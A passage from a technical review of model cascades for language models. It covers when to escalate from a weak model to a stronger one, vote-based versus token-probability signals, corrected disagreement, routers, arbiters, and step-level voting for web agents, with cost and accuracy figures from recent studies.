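Several recent cascades do not use votes because voting requires extra calls. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) excludes agreement scores for this reason and tests nine signals that need only one answer, most of them based on token probabilities. On five benchmarks, two-model cascades beat the best single model at the same budget by an average of 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points, depending on the signal and the benchmark. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model added at most 0.43 points and usually nothing.

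Khan Academy, an online education provider, tested a cascade on recorded conversations between students and an AI tutor. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Burleigh (2026) used models to judge whether students had shown that they understood a concept, and compared 2,100 of these judgments with those of experts. Burleigh rejected repeated sampling because it multiplies the cost, and instead had the small model state its confidence in each judgment. The best cascade, from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, cost 76% less than Opus alone. Its agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.802, compared with 0.783 for Haiku and 0.819 for Opus, so it closed about half of the small gap between the two models.

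Stated confidence does not work with every model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used only three different confidence values in all its judgments, nearly all of them close to 100%, and no threshold made its cascade as accurate as the large model. Votes might have separated its judgments better, but Burleigh did not test this.

Amazon tested a cascade that fills in missing details in its product catalogue, such as a product's material or size. In *Improving Cascade Routing for Structured Attribute Generation with Heterogeneous Confidence*, Mansoori, Scarinci and colleagues (2026) used the average token probability of a single answer from a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters to decide which examples to send to a model with 235 billion parameters. The cascade sent 19.3% of 408,000 examples to the larger model. The share of proposed values that were correct rose from 79.1% to 81.5%, but the system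 found 86.2% of the values it should have filled in, down from 90.2%.

The paper reports a cost of 4.6 times that of the small model, compared with 19.8 times for the large model alone. The formula above gives 1 + 0.193 × 19.8, or 4.8, probably because the paper doesn't count the small model's discarded answers to escalated examples. Mansoori and colleagues did not test agreement either, so the results from the two services don't show whether voting would have been a better way to choose which questions to escalate.

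Burleigh notes that GPT-5.4 costs about ten times as much per token as GPT-5.4-nano. At that ratio, a cascade that takes a confidence score from one answer by the weak model and escalates 30% of questions costs 40% as much as using the strong model alone. Taking five votes from the weak model instead, with the same escalation rate, raises the cost to 80%. Even if the votes reduced escalation to zero, the cost would be 50%, more than the single-answer cascade, so the votes are worth paying for only if they make the final answers more accurate.

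Repeated samples can justify their cost when other ways of deciding whether to call the stronger model work poorly. On GSM8K, Yue and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide from the question alone whether to call GPT-4. That cascade reached 89.2% accuracy at 34% of the baseline cost, while voting over samples in mixed formats reached 91.7% at 24%. Asking GPT-3.5-turbo to check its own answer cost 14% of the baseline but reached only 86.2% accuracy.

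Votes are also practical for agents, which choose actions over many steps. In *Inference-Time Distillation*, Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025) sampled three actions from GPT-4.1-mini at each step and called Claude Sonnet 4.5 unless all three matched. They chose sampling over token probabilities because a probability measured after one chain of reasoning doesn't reflect the other chains the model could have written. GPT-4.1-mini also received examples of Sonnet solving similar tasks.

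| Setup | ALFWorld success | Cost | AppWorld success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet alone | 89% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with examples | 87% | 43% | 55% | 15% |
| The same, plus the vote | 96% | 41% | 66% | 29% |

On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the vote improved success at no extra cost. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate apps such as email and calendars, it added 11 points but doubled the cost. The cascade nearly matched Sonnet on the easiest AppWorld tasks (91% compared with 96%) but fell far behind on the hardest (43% compared with 71%), so the three samples probably agreed on many wrong steps.

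Another alternative to a cascade is to use a single mid-priced model. On AppWorld, GPT-4.1 without examples solved 51% of tasks at 56% of Sonnet's cost, so the cascade was both cheaper and better. But in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, using the mid-priced model for every question beat the cascade. Both comparisons used only average results, so they don't show whether the strong model would do better on the questions that escalate.

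### Waiting times and reused prompts

A cascade makes most users wait less and some wait longer. Suppose a weak answer takes 4 seconds and a strong one 20, and 30% of questions escalate. If the system draws the weak samples in parallel, the average wait is 4 + 0.3 × 20 = 10 seconds. Users with escalated questions wait 24 seconds, 4 seconds longer than if the system had called the strong model directly. Burleigh's cascade reduced the average wait by 61%, but its escalated cases also took the combined time of both models.

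A system that draws samples in parallel can often decide before the slowest one arrives. With five samples and a threshold of 0.6, it can accept an answer as soon as three samples match and cancel any samples still running. If the rule requires all samples to match, it can call the strong model at the first mismatch. Drawing samples one at a time uses less compute but takes longer.

*Cluster, Route, Escalate* (Moslem, Kacmajor and colleagues, 2026) groups questions by topic and sends them straight to the strong model if the weak model usually fails on that topic. For the remaining topics, a small classifier uses the weak model's answer to decide whether to escalate. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) monitors token probabilities as the weak model writes and can escalate before the answer is finished. Voting cannot escalate this early because it compares finished answers.

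The cost of extra samples depends heavily on prompt length. The formula above includes the prompt's cost in every sample, but some providers process the prompt once and return several answers. Yue and colleagues paid for the weak model's long prompt only once per format, so 20 GPT-3.5-turbo samples cost 12% as much as three GPT-4 samples. Mansoori and colleagues assumed 1,000 input tokens and 20 output tokens per request. With those lengths, if an output token costs four times as much as an input token, five answers to one shared prompt cost 1.3 times as much as one answer.

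Sharing a prompt across samples saves much less money with reasoning models. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost when reasoning was switched on. Even if the prompt makes up all of the remaining cost, five samples with a shared prompt cost about 4.8 times as much as one.

Storing a processed prompt for later requests can also cost money. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) lists Claude Haiku's storage rates as $1.25 per million tokens for five minutes and $2.00 for an hour. Five requests sent at once may each process the prompt from scratch, because no stored copy exists yet. The strong model cannot use the weak model's stored copy, because each model processes text into its own internal numbers.

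Putting several questions into one prompt also spreads its cost. Yue and colleagues put four questions in each GPT-3.5-turbo request and escalated each one separately. On GSM8K, this lowered the cost from 40% to 33% of the baseline, but accuracy fell from 94.7% to 92.4%.

Companies that run models on their own hardware pay for computing time rather than tokens, and parallel samples take up capacity that other users' requests need. Moslem and colleagues measured how long each model took while serving many requests at once. Choosing models by time per token could favor one that generated tokens quickly but wrote long answers. Choosing them by the full time per request, measured separately for each topic, cut the average time per request by 20% to 22% on a set of telecommunications problems, with similar accuracy. On all three of their benchmarks, moving from one graphics processor per model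 to two changed which models were best to use, so a company that changes its hardware has to measure again.

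## When a stronger model is worth calling

A split vote is evidence about the weak model only. Calling the strong model pays off if it is more likely to be right on the same question, so the value of escalation is a difference:

$$\text{value} = P(\text{strong model's answer is right}) - P(\text{weak model's answer is right})$$

Suppose the weak model's answer has a 40% chance of being right on one question and a 60% chance on another. A system that escalates the least certain answers first will pick the first question. But if the strong model has a 45% chance of being right on the first question and a 95% chance on the second, escalation adds 5 percentage points on the first and 35 on the second.

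### Questions that defeat both models

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* compares two Gemma-3 models, with 1 and 12 billion parameters, on 250 GSM8K problems. The small model solved 37.2% of them and the large one 48.4%, and at least one of the two solved 57.2%. Those figures imply this breakdown:

| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 71 | 22 |
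| Small model wrong | 50 | 107 |

Escalation can correct only 50 of the small model's 157 errors. Neither model solved the other 107 problems, so escalating them costs money and gains nothing. On another 22 problems, escalation replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

Semantic entropy, computed from ten of the small model's samples, predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871. It was worse at predicting which problems the small model would get wrong and the large model would get right, with an AUROC of 0.734. In a second test on 150 other problems, the AUROCs were 0.863 and 0.648.

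Rescues are harder to predict because they are most common at medium difficulty. Both models solve the easiest problems and both fail on the hardest, where the small model's samples are also likely to disagree. Accuracies at different escalation rates show that escalating the 43 or so problems with the highest entropy gained about 13 correct answers, fewer than the 19 or so gained from the next 49. The 49 after those gained only 7, and escalating the remaining 109 lost 11.

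The cascade therefore did best when it escalated 56% of the problems, reaching 52.8% accuracy. The large model alone reached 48.4%. The cascade did better because it kept some of the small model's correct answers to problems that the large model would have got wrong. With ten samples per problem, it cost 39% more than always calling the large model, if cost is proportional to the number of parameters. With five samples, some thresholds made the cascade cheaper than the large model and at least as accurate.

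*Pyramid MoA* (2026) adds the price of the call to the decision. If a right answer is worth *V* and the call costs *c*, escalation pays when

$$P(\text{weak wrong}) > P(\text{strong wrong}) + \frac{c}{V}$$

The paper calls the first term on the right the imperfection barrier and the second the cost barrier. Suppose a right answer is worth $1, the call costs 2 cents, and the strong model is wrong 30% of the time. The call is then worth making only if the weak answer has more than a 32% chance of being wrong, and 30 of those 32 points come from the strong model's errors. When right answers are valuable and calls are cheap, the main reason not to escalate is that the strong model may also be wrong.

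### The best rule for a limited number of calls

Noorani and colleagues prove that a system with a limited number of strong calls should rank questions by the value of escalation. Let *q*(*y*) be the chance that an answer *y* is correct and *t* the chance that the strong model's answer is correct. After the weak model has given the answers *y*₁ to *yₙ*, the value is

$$\Delta = t - \max_i q(y_i)$$

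The best system calls the strong model only if Δ, the change in expected accuracy from the call, is above a threshold. Otherwise, it keeps the weak answer that is most likely to be correct, which has an expected accuracy equal to the largest *q*(*yᵢ*). Because each call changes expected accuracy by Δ, a fixed number of calls raises accuracy the most when used on the questions with the largest Δ. The threshold is never negative, so the system makes fewer calls than its budget allows if further calls would lower accuracy.

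A longer version of the theorem also covers how many weak samples to draw. Another sample is worth its price only if it is expected to improve enough on the best option so far, and this expected improvement never grows as more samples are drawn.

### Corrected disagreement

A deployed system knows neither *q* nor *t*, because both depend on the correct answer. Noorani and colleagues replace them with a score that they call corrected disagreement, which needs no answer key. Let *s*(*y*) be the probability that the strong model gives the answer *y*. Given the question, they treat the strong model's answer and the correct answer as independent, so the chance that the two match is

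$$t = \sum_y q(y)\,s(y)$$

The one approximation is to replace the unknown *q* with *s*, which treats the strong model's answer distribution as the probability that each answer is correct:

$$\Delta \approx \sum_y s(y)^2 - \max_i s(y_i)$$

The sum is the chance that two independent answers from the strong model match. Subtracting both terms from 1 turns matches into disagreements and gives the final score:

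$$S = \min_i P(\text{strong differs from } y_i) - P(\text{strong differs from itself})$$

Suppose the weak model answers A, while the strong model answers B with probability 0.9, A with probability 0.05, and C with probability 0.05. The strong model's answer differs from the weak model's 95% of the time. Two of the strong model's own answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.815, so they differ 18.5% of the time. The score is 0.95 − 0.185, or about 0.77, and the question is a good candidate for escalation.

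Now suppose the strong model spreads its answers evenly over ten possibilities, one of which is the weak model's answer. Its answer differs from the weak one 90% of the time, but two of its own samples also differ 90% of the time, so the score is 0. The strong model is guessing, and its guess is no better than the weak answer. Without the correction for self-disagreement, the two questions would score 0.95 and 0.90, and a system would treat them almost alike.

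The approximation is exact if the strong model's answer distribution matches the true probabilities, and it generally improves as the strong model becomes more accurate. It fails badly when the strong model repeats a wrong answer. If the weak answer is right and the strong model always gives the same wrong one, the score is 1, the highest possible value, while the true value of escalation is −1. Subtracting self-disagreement lowers the score when the strong model's answers vary between samples, but it doesn't help when the model makes the same error every time.

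Measuring the score directly would require several strong answers per question, which would defeat the purpose of a cascade. The researchers instead sample both models on a set of training questions, count how often the answers differ, and train two small probes on the weak model's hidden states. One probe predicts how often the strong model will disagree with a given weak answer. The other uses only the question to predict how often the strong model will disagree with itself. In use, the system needs only one answer from the weak model and that model's hidden states. The weak model has to be open because the probes read its hidden states, but the strong model can be a closed commercial one.

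### How agreement compared

Noorani and colleagues tested the score on MATH-500, on SPIDER, where models write database queries, and on AceCode, where they write programs. They used a different pair of models for each benchmark, such as Phi-3.5-mini and GPT-4o mini for MATH-500. The table gives accuracy when the weak model draws eight samples and the system escalates 20% of questions. The correctness probe is a classifier trained on an answer key to predict whether the weak model's answer is right, and perfect routing uses the true value of escalation.

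| Rule for choosing what to escalate | MATH-500 | SPIDER | AceCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 46.7% | 54.4% | 44.9% |
| Agreement share | 56.8% | 62.0% | 49.4% |
| Correctness probe | 54.3% | 63.6% | 50.3% |
| Corrected disagreement | 57.5% | 64.2% | 52.0% |
| Perfect routing | 66.2% | 74.2% | 64.8% |

On MATH-500, where answers are easy to match, the agreement share did almost as well as corrected disagreement, and slightly better when the system escalated half of the questions (69.4% compared with 68.6%). The agreement share did worse on queries and especially on programs, where it captured less than a quarter of the gain from perfect routing. Part of the problem on AceCode may be that the researchers used a language model to group programs instead of comparing their output.

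Corrected disagreement also works with only one sample from the weak model, but the system then loses the benefit of majority voting. On MATH-500, one sample with corrected disagreement reached 51.3%, compared with 56.8% for eight samples with the agreement share. On AceCode, where voting did not improve the weak model's answers, one sample with corrected disagreement reached 51.9% and beat eight samples with the agreement share. Extra samples can therefore be worth drawing when voting improves the answer, even if another score decides when to escalate.

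Estimating the weak model's errors more accurately would not close the gap. In a separate comparison, the researchers used many samples to estimate the true probabilities behind each score. Corrected disagreement worked better than knowing the exact chance that the weak answer was wrong, as long as the system escalated no more than 40% of questions. At very high escalation rates, knowing that chance worked slightly better because it avoids replacing right answers.

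Agreement did worst in WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must find and buy a suitable product. Qwen3-8B chose each action, and the system could escalate single steps to a model trained for this task. With about 40% of steps escalated, the agent completed 46.0% of 200 tasks when the steps were selected by corrected disagreement, 20.0% when they were selected at random, and 14.5% when they were selected by the agreement share. Agreement was also worse than random with 20% and 60% of steps escalated, possibly because many steps in a shop allow several equally good actions.

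The correction for self-disagreement mattered a great deal in WebShop, where disagreement between the two models gave only 26.0% without it. It made no clear difference on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark on which the strong model, GPT-5-mini, also struggled.

### A strong model that is no more accurate

Escalating can lower accuracy on average if developers choose the stronger model by price or reputation. In the GPQA experiment from *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1 nano alone reached 30% accuracy, mini reached 40% and the full GPT-4.1 reached 33%. A cascade that escalated on low agreement reached 36% at best, only two points above the best result from random routing, because it sent the low-agreement questions to the full model, which was the most expensive but less accurate than mini.

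Corrected disagreement would probably not have prevented this. GPT-4.1 usually gave the same answer across samples on these questions, so there was little self-disagreement to subtract. Whenever it repeated a wrong answer and a cheaper model was right, the score would have favored escalation.

Even perfect routing would have reached only 44%, four points more than using mini for everything. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* recommends running both models on labelled questions to check this margin before building a cascade. If perfect routing barely beats the best single model, no score can make the cascade worthwhile. The margin was 8.8 points on the GSM8K problems but only 2.1 on generated arithmetic problems. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the researchers stopped testing scores because both models lacked the facts. Retrieval is more promising for such questions than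 a larger model.

### Two AUROCs instead of one

Bouchard shows that if the thresholds in a cascade are optimal, the questions right at each threshold have the same ratio of expected accuracy gain from escalation to expected cost of the further calls. If questions at the first threshold gained 4 points of accuracy per dollar and those at the second gained 1, escalating a few more questions at the first and a few fewer at the second would raise accuracy for the same money.

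A cascade of two models has one threshold, and the ratio at that threshold is the accuracy that a slightly larger budget would add. The condition applies to borderline questions, not to the average escalated question. On the GSM8K problems, escalating every problem still raised accuracy on average, although escalating the last 109 lowered it.

A second result explains why a good AUROC for the weak model's errors is not enough. Compare a cascade with one that escalates the same number of questions at random, and average the difference in accuracy over all escalation rates. For two models, this average gain is

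$$G = a_w(1-a_w)\left(A_w-\tfrac12\right) - a_s(1-a_s)\left(A_s-\tfrac12\right)$$

Here *a_w* and *a_s* are the accuracies of the weak and strong models. *A_w* is the AUROC of the weak model's confidence score for predicting the weak model's correctness, and *A_s* is the AUROC of the same score for predicting the strong model's correctness. A score that mainly measures how hard a question is for any model raises both AUROC terms, which partly cancel.

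On GSM8K, the small model's accuracy of 0.372 and AUROC of 0.871 give 0.087 for the formula's first term. The large model's accuracy was 0.484, and the small model's entropy predicted the large model's correctness with an AUROC of 0.639, which gives a second term of 0.035. The predicted gain is 5.2 points, close to the average of about 5.3 points implied by the measured accuracies. If the entropy had carried no information about the large model's correctness, the gain would have been 8.7 points.

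Bouchard also simulated confidence scores that all predicted the current model's correctness with an AUROC of 0.9 but differed in how much of their signal came from difficulty shared by all the models. The cascades could use up to three models. The table gives their percentage-point gain over random escalation at the first model.

| Benchmark | No shared difficulty | Half of the signal | As much as possible |
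|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| TriviaQA | 5.7 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| MATH | 3.9 | 1.7 | −1.1 |
| SimpleQA | 3.2 | 0.4 | −1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 5.3 | 2.5 | −0.1 |

A disagreement score with an AUROC of 0.9 against the weak model's errors can therefore be useful or do worse than chance. Developers who test the score only against those errors cannot tell which.

With real scores, two-model cascades beat the best single model by 2.1 to 8.2 points, but only part of that gain comes from choosing the right questions. The largest gains were on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where the scores were close to chance at identifying the questions that escalation would correct (AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.53). The cascades probably also gain by spending money that a single model often leaves unspent because the next model is too expensive. With one of the scores, the cascades on SimpleQA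 spent an extra 60% of the available budget on average. Escalating at random would also have used that money.

Training a score to predict how much the next model would improve on the current one can work better than training it to predict whether the current model is right. Bouchard fitted a similar classifier for each target, using embeddings of the question and the answer. In two-model cascades, predicting improvement raised the gain from 5.3 to 7.2 points on TriviaQA and from 4.7 to 7.3 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. It also helped on MATH and SimpleQA but made no difference on MMLU. This training requires graded answers from both models.

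### Predicting the strong model's confidence

The value of escalation depends on how well the stronger model would answer, so some cascades predict this before calling it. Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, built such a cascade from Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. They ran the large model once on a set of training questions, sorted its answers into ten groups by entropy and computed the accuracy of each group. They then trained a small language model, with 86 million parameters, to predict the accuracy of a question's group from the question alone. Running it adds less than 1% to the compute needed for the weak model.

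A second classifier makes the decision. It combines the forecast with the weak model's probabilities for the answer options at different layers, and learns to recognize questions that the weak model gets wrong and the strong one gets right. The system doesn't draw repeated samples.

The researchers compared this cascade with an older one that escalates when the weak model's top answer has a low probability. On five sets of multiple-choice questions, the new cascade matched the older one's accuracy with fewer escalations. When the older cascade escalated 20% of questions, the new one needed to escalate only 9% to 18%. Total costs fell by 5.8% to 42.5%, depending on the questions and the escalation rate.

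Much of the improvement came from using the weak model's inner layers. A version without the forecast of the large model's confidence did slightly better overall on two of the five question sets, including BoolQ, the yes-or-no set with the 42.5% saving. The forecast helped most on MMLU and on the harder of two sets of science questions. It was poorly calibrated in general, but on MMLU it predicted whether the 70-billion-parameter model would be right with an AUROC of 0.724 before that model had processed the question. Replacing the forecast with the large model's actual confidence improved the cascade further on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, so a better forecast could still help there.

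### Choosing a model before any answer

A router chooses a model from the question alone, so questions sent to the strong model avoid the cost and delay of a weak answer. Suppose a strong answer costs eight times as much as a weak one and 30% of questions need it. If the router costs almost nothing to run, the average cost per question is 0.7 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.1 weak answers. A cascade with five votes costs 7.4, and one with a single weak answer costs 3.4. Routing is therefore much cheaper than the five-vote cascade but only slightly cheaper than the single-answer one.

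How well a router works depends on how much the wording of a question reveals about whether the small model will get it wrong. On the generated arithmetic problems, simply multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations predicted the small model's errors with AUROCs of 0.839 and 0.830 in two runs. Semantic entropy from ten samples scored 0.830 and 0.867, a difference within the noise. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* first treated the entropy result as a success but withdrew that conclusion after the comparison.

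On GSM8K, the researchers measured difficulty by the number of calculation steps in the reference solution, which a real router would not have. Step count predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of only 0.649, compared with 0.871 for entropy. Two problems with the same number of steps can differ in how reliably the model solves them, and that difference shows up in the samples.

The paper also tests a router that looks up similar past questions and checks how the models did on them. Its AUROC fell from 0.908 to 0.518 on a new set of questions. Where the original questions followed a regular pattern, the router had mostly been finding questions of equal difficulty. A router that works well on one kind of request may therefore fail when users start asking something else, and developers should compare it with a simple measure of difficulty before trusting it.

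Few studies compare routers and cascades directly. In the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 experiments, voting beat a classifier that read only the question, and it cost less. An earlier version of Bouchard's paper reported that routing before generation often beat a cascade, but the main experiments in the current version test only cascades that score an answer after generating it. The paper notes that routers, or systems that combine routing with a cascade, may behave differently.

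## Extra reasoning and arbitration after a split vote

A system can escalate without a stronger model by having the same model reason for longer, giving it documents to read, or adding an arbiter to choose between the rival answers. These options matter most to developers who already use the strongest model they can afford.

### Reasoning for longer

DynaThink (2024) draws several quick answers and switches to slower reasoning if they disagree. *CP-Router* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares it with its own trigger, which uses token probabilities instead of repeated samples. The comparison paired ordinary models with versions of the same size that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length, so an escalated question got more reasoning but not a larger model.

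CP-Router reads the probability of each multiple-choice option from one short answer. It then uses conformal prediction, which sets a cutoff from labelled questions so that the options above it include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 80%. If only one option is above the cutoff, the system accepts it. If several are, it sends the question to the reasoning model. With a cutoff of 0.2, probabilities of 0.85, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02 leave one option, while 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05 leave two.

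The table gives results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The percentages in brackets are the tokens saved compared with using the reasoning model for every question.

| Benchmark | Short answers only | Reasoning only | Vote trigger | Token-probability trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 46.9% | 93.4% | 77.3% (1.3%) | 92.4% (22.8%) |
| High-school mathematics | 31.5% | 84.3% | 71.3% (5.3%) | 84.7% (7.3%) |
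| College mathematics | 36.2% | 83.8% | 72.5% (5.8%) | 82.5% (7.5%) |
| LogiQA (logic) | 44.9% | 59.9% | 52.3% (17.0%) | 59.5% (21.7%) |
| GPQA | 25.2% | 44.0% | 36.2% (12.6%) | 44.7% (7.9%) |
| STEM questions | 30.4% | 79.0% | 62.1% (1.0%) | 77.3% (7.5%) |

The vote trigger lost 8 to 17 points of accuracy because it accepted wrong short answers that agreed with each other. It also saved few tokens overall, since the repeated samples used most of what it saved on reasoning. However, the short answers were wrong more than half of the time on every benchmark, which is a bad starting point for any vote, and Su and colleagues ran DynaThink only to compare it with their own method. Conformal prediction may not be essential, since escalating whenever the top option's probability was below 0.6 did almost as well on most of the benchmarks.

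Other systems also make this decision without a vote. In *When to Think Deeply* (2026), the model writes one short answer, and a controller checks its token probabilities and looks for signs of trouble such as repetition or a missing final answer. *ThinkSwitcher* (2025) uses repeated samples only for training. It measures how often a model's short and long responses to each training question are correct, and trains a small network to predict both rates from the question. The deployed system can then choose between a short and a long response before the model writes anything.

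*Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) warns that longer reasoning may produce no answer, repeat the original mistake, or change a correct answer. A second vote after longer reasoning is also somewhat weaker evidence than the first, because a reasoning model's wrong answers are more likely to match each other. On MATH-500, Althoubi counted 339 distinct answers from Qwen3 with thinking on and 522 with it off, but did not establish that having fewer distinct answers makes majority voting less accurate.

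### Retrieving documents

If the samples disagree because the model lacks a fact, a search may supply it. *To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?* (2025) tests using disagreement between GPT-3 samples to decide when to search. Searching every time took almost twice as many searches as the selective approaches and gave an F1 score of 0.552 or 0.538 (out of 1), depending on how the system wrote its queries. A trigger that used entailment between samples scored 0.535, and one that only compared their words scored 0.524 with the fewest searches.

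The choice of score mattered a lot, since a trigger that grouped the samples by meaning reached only 0.411. Searching less often also may not save money, because the system makes several model calls to decide whether to search, and those calls can cost more than the search itself.

Most retrieval triggers avoid the extra computation of repeated sampling by using a single answer. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) computes uncertainty from that answer's token probabilities. On two sets of factual questions, accuracy without retrieval fell steadily as the system accepted more uncertain answers. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes several other triggers. FLARE drafts the next sentence and searches if any token's probability is too low, SeaKR uses the model's internal states, and Self-RAG trains the model to output a special token when it needs documents.

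According to the survey, irrelevant or conflicting documents can also add uncertainty, so retrieval is useful only if it removes more uncertainty than it adds. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) examined a company's deployed system in which an agent plans its own searches. Of the differences between runs that the researchers could trace to a particular step, 53.5% began in retrieval, often because the same question led to different search plans. A vote taken after retrieval may therefore split because the samples were based on different documents. Giving every sample the same documents avoids this, but any error in those documents can lead to wrong answers in all the samples.

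### Letting an arbiter overturn the majority

An arbiter can choose an answer that only a minority of samples gave. The arbiter in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) is a judge model that reads the full reasoning behind every candidate answer. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from example grids, the judge solved a net seven more instances than a majority vote, and in all seven the correct answer was in the minority. On one puzzle, 12 solvers gave the same wrong answer, 8 gave a different wrong one, and only 1 was right.

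Reading the reasoning can also bias the choice. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) studied cases where a model's answer partway through its reasoning differed from its final answer. Models that compared the two traces tended to prefer the final one, even when the traces were unlabeled and their order was balanced. Replacing the traces with summaries of similar length reduced this bias, but accuracy improved only slightly on one benchmark and fell on another. The paper instead recommends asking other models to solve the question independently.

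*ARBITER* (Cai, Kulik and Choudhury, 2026) also collects new solutions, but from the same model. It first takes a vote over 24 samples. If the samples give more than one answer, it compares the top two using two further sets of solutions. For the first set, the model states what the question is asking before solving it. For the second, the model receives an interpretation of the question that matches one of the rival answers, and solves the problem again with that interpretation as a hypothesis.

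Let *b*₁ and *b*₂ be the original votes for the leading answer and the runner-up, and let *f* and *g* be the corresponding counts in the two new sets. The score is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{b_2+1}{b_1+1} + r_f \ln\frac{f_2+1}{f_1+1} + r_g \ln\frac{g_2+1}{g_1+1}$$

Each weight *r* is the fraction of new solutions in a set that end in one of the top two answers, so a set with many other answers counts for less. The runner-up wins if the score is above zero.

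In one case, the majority answer led by 18 votes to 4 but was wrong. The runner-up won the first new set by 13 to 8 and the second by 4 to 0. If both weights are 1, the three terms are −1.34, 0.44 and 1.61, which add up to 0.72, so the method chose the runner-up. Pooling all the votes would have kept the wrong answer, by 26 to 21. ARBITER treats each set as a single opinion, however many solutions it contains, because solutions from the same model tend to share mistakes.

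Across three models and three mathematics benchmarks, ARBITER overturned 168 majority answers. It corrected 78 wrong answers, replaced 35 right answers with wrong ones, and changed 55 wrong answers to other wrong answers. The net gain was 43 correct answers out of 6,267, or 0.7 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, rising from 51.6% to 54.6% on MATH-500. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, one of the top two answers was correct on 97.3% of the problems. Voting got 94.5% right and ARBITER got 94.8%, a gain of 0.3 points out of the 2.8 possible from always choosing correctly between the top two.

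Many simpler correction methods made results worse, including having the model review its own solutions or judge the reasoning behind them. When the majority is already right more than 90% of the time, an arbiter has far more chances to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one. The judge on ARC-AGI-2 may have done better because it chose between answers from different solvers rather than repeated samples from one prompt.

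ARBITER's extra solutions also cost money, and Cai and colleagues did not compare it with other methods at the same cost. But on GSM8K, raising the number of ordinary samples from 24 to 56 did not improve the vote, so ARBITER's gain there probably does not come from extra sampling alone.

### Voting at every step of an agent's work

An agent makes many decisions in a row, and one bad click can take it somewhere it never recovers from. Lee and colleagues built CATTS (Confidence-Aware Test-Time Scaling) to spend extra computation only on contested steps. Their agent browses the web using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. At each step, the system works as follows:

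1. The model reads the current page and proposes several next actions, such as clicking a link, typing text or scrolling.
2. The system groups equivalent actions. A language model compares typed text and final answers, and keeps them separate if it is unsure.
3. The system computes the vote entropy or 1 minus the vote margin.
4. If the score is at or below a threshold, the agent carries out the most popular action. If it is above the threshold, an arbiter picks one of the proposed actions.

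The arbiter is another call to the same model, which is given the task, the earlier actions, the current page and one action from each group. With a threshold of 0.5 on the margin score, a vote of 4 to 1 scores 0.4, so the agent takes the majority action. A vote of 3 to 1 to 1 scores 0.6, so the agent calls the arbiter to decide.

Lee and colleagues tested the system on WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks that a program can check, and on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on real websites that another model grades. All methods in the table except the first use five proposals per step.

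| Method | WebArena-Lite success | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| Majority vote | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| Arbiter at every step | 42.8% | 442,000 | 27.4% | 960,000 |
| CATTS with entropy | 45.5% | 409,000 | 32.0% | 922,000 |
| CATTS with margin | 47.9% | 405,000 | 30.0% | 906,000 |

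On WebArena-Lite, the margin version raised success by 5.5 points over majority voting and used 12% fewer tokens. The extra arbiter calls should have increased token use, so its runs were probably shorter. CATTS still used more than four times as many tokens as a single proposal. On Online-Mind2Web, voting did worse than a single proposal, so the gain was 11.8 points over voting but only 9.4 points over a single proposal.

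On Online-Mind2Web, the success rate of voting fell to 15.1% when the number of proposals rose to 20 per step. Adding arbiters worked better at first. With ten arbiter calls at every step and a vote over their choices, success reached 44.6% on WebArena-Lite and 30.7% on Online-Mind2Web. CATTS did better on both benchmarks with far fewer tokens.

Using the arbiter at every step did harm when the proposals already agreed. In one task, the agent had to find meat substitutes in an online grocery store. Nine of ten proposals were to scroll down, which was correct because the category was further down the page. The arbiter chose the tenth, which was to click on "Pantry Staples", and the task failed. Because the arbiter is the same model that made the proposals, its decision amounts to one more judgment of the same page, and here it overrode nine others.

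Lee and colleagues looked for this pattern in 495 runs. The success rate was 46.9% when the arbiter never overruled a majority with a margin above 0.7, 36.6% when it did so once, and 29.6% when it did so two or more times. Task difficulty may explain part of this difference, because harder tasks take more steps and give the arbiter more chances to overrule a majority. But a comparison with majority voting also fits the pattern, since the arbiter lowered success by 4.4 points on tasks with little disagreement and raised it by 4 to 6 points on tasks with more.

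The best CATTS results are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried seven thresholds and picked the best one using the same tasks they reported results on. With five proposals on WebArena-Lite, the margin version's success rate ranged from 44.2% to 47.9% across thresholds and averaged 45.6%, still above the majority vote's 42.4%. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 are the same rule under the method's formula when there are five votes, yet they scored 45.5% and 47.9%, so much of the variation between thresholds seems to be chance.

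A threshold chosen on a random 10% of the tasks scored 1.0 to 1.8 points lower than the best threshold, and the researchers suggest 0.5 as a default. The method also beat majority voting with other models on WebArena-Lite, raising success from 34.5% to 40.6% with Qwen3.5-122B and from 42.2% to 44.0% with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

### Repeating the whole task

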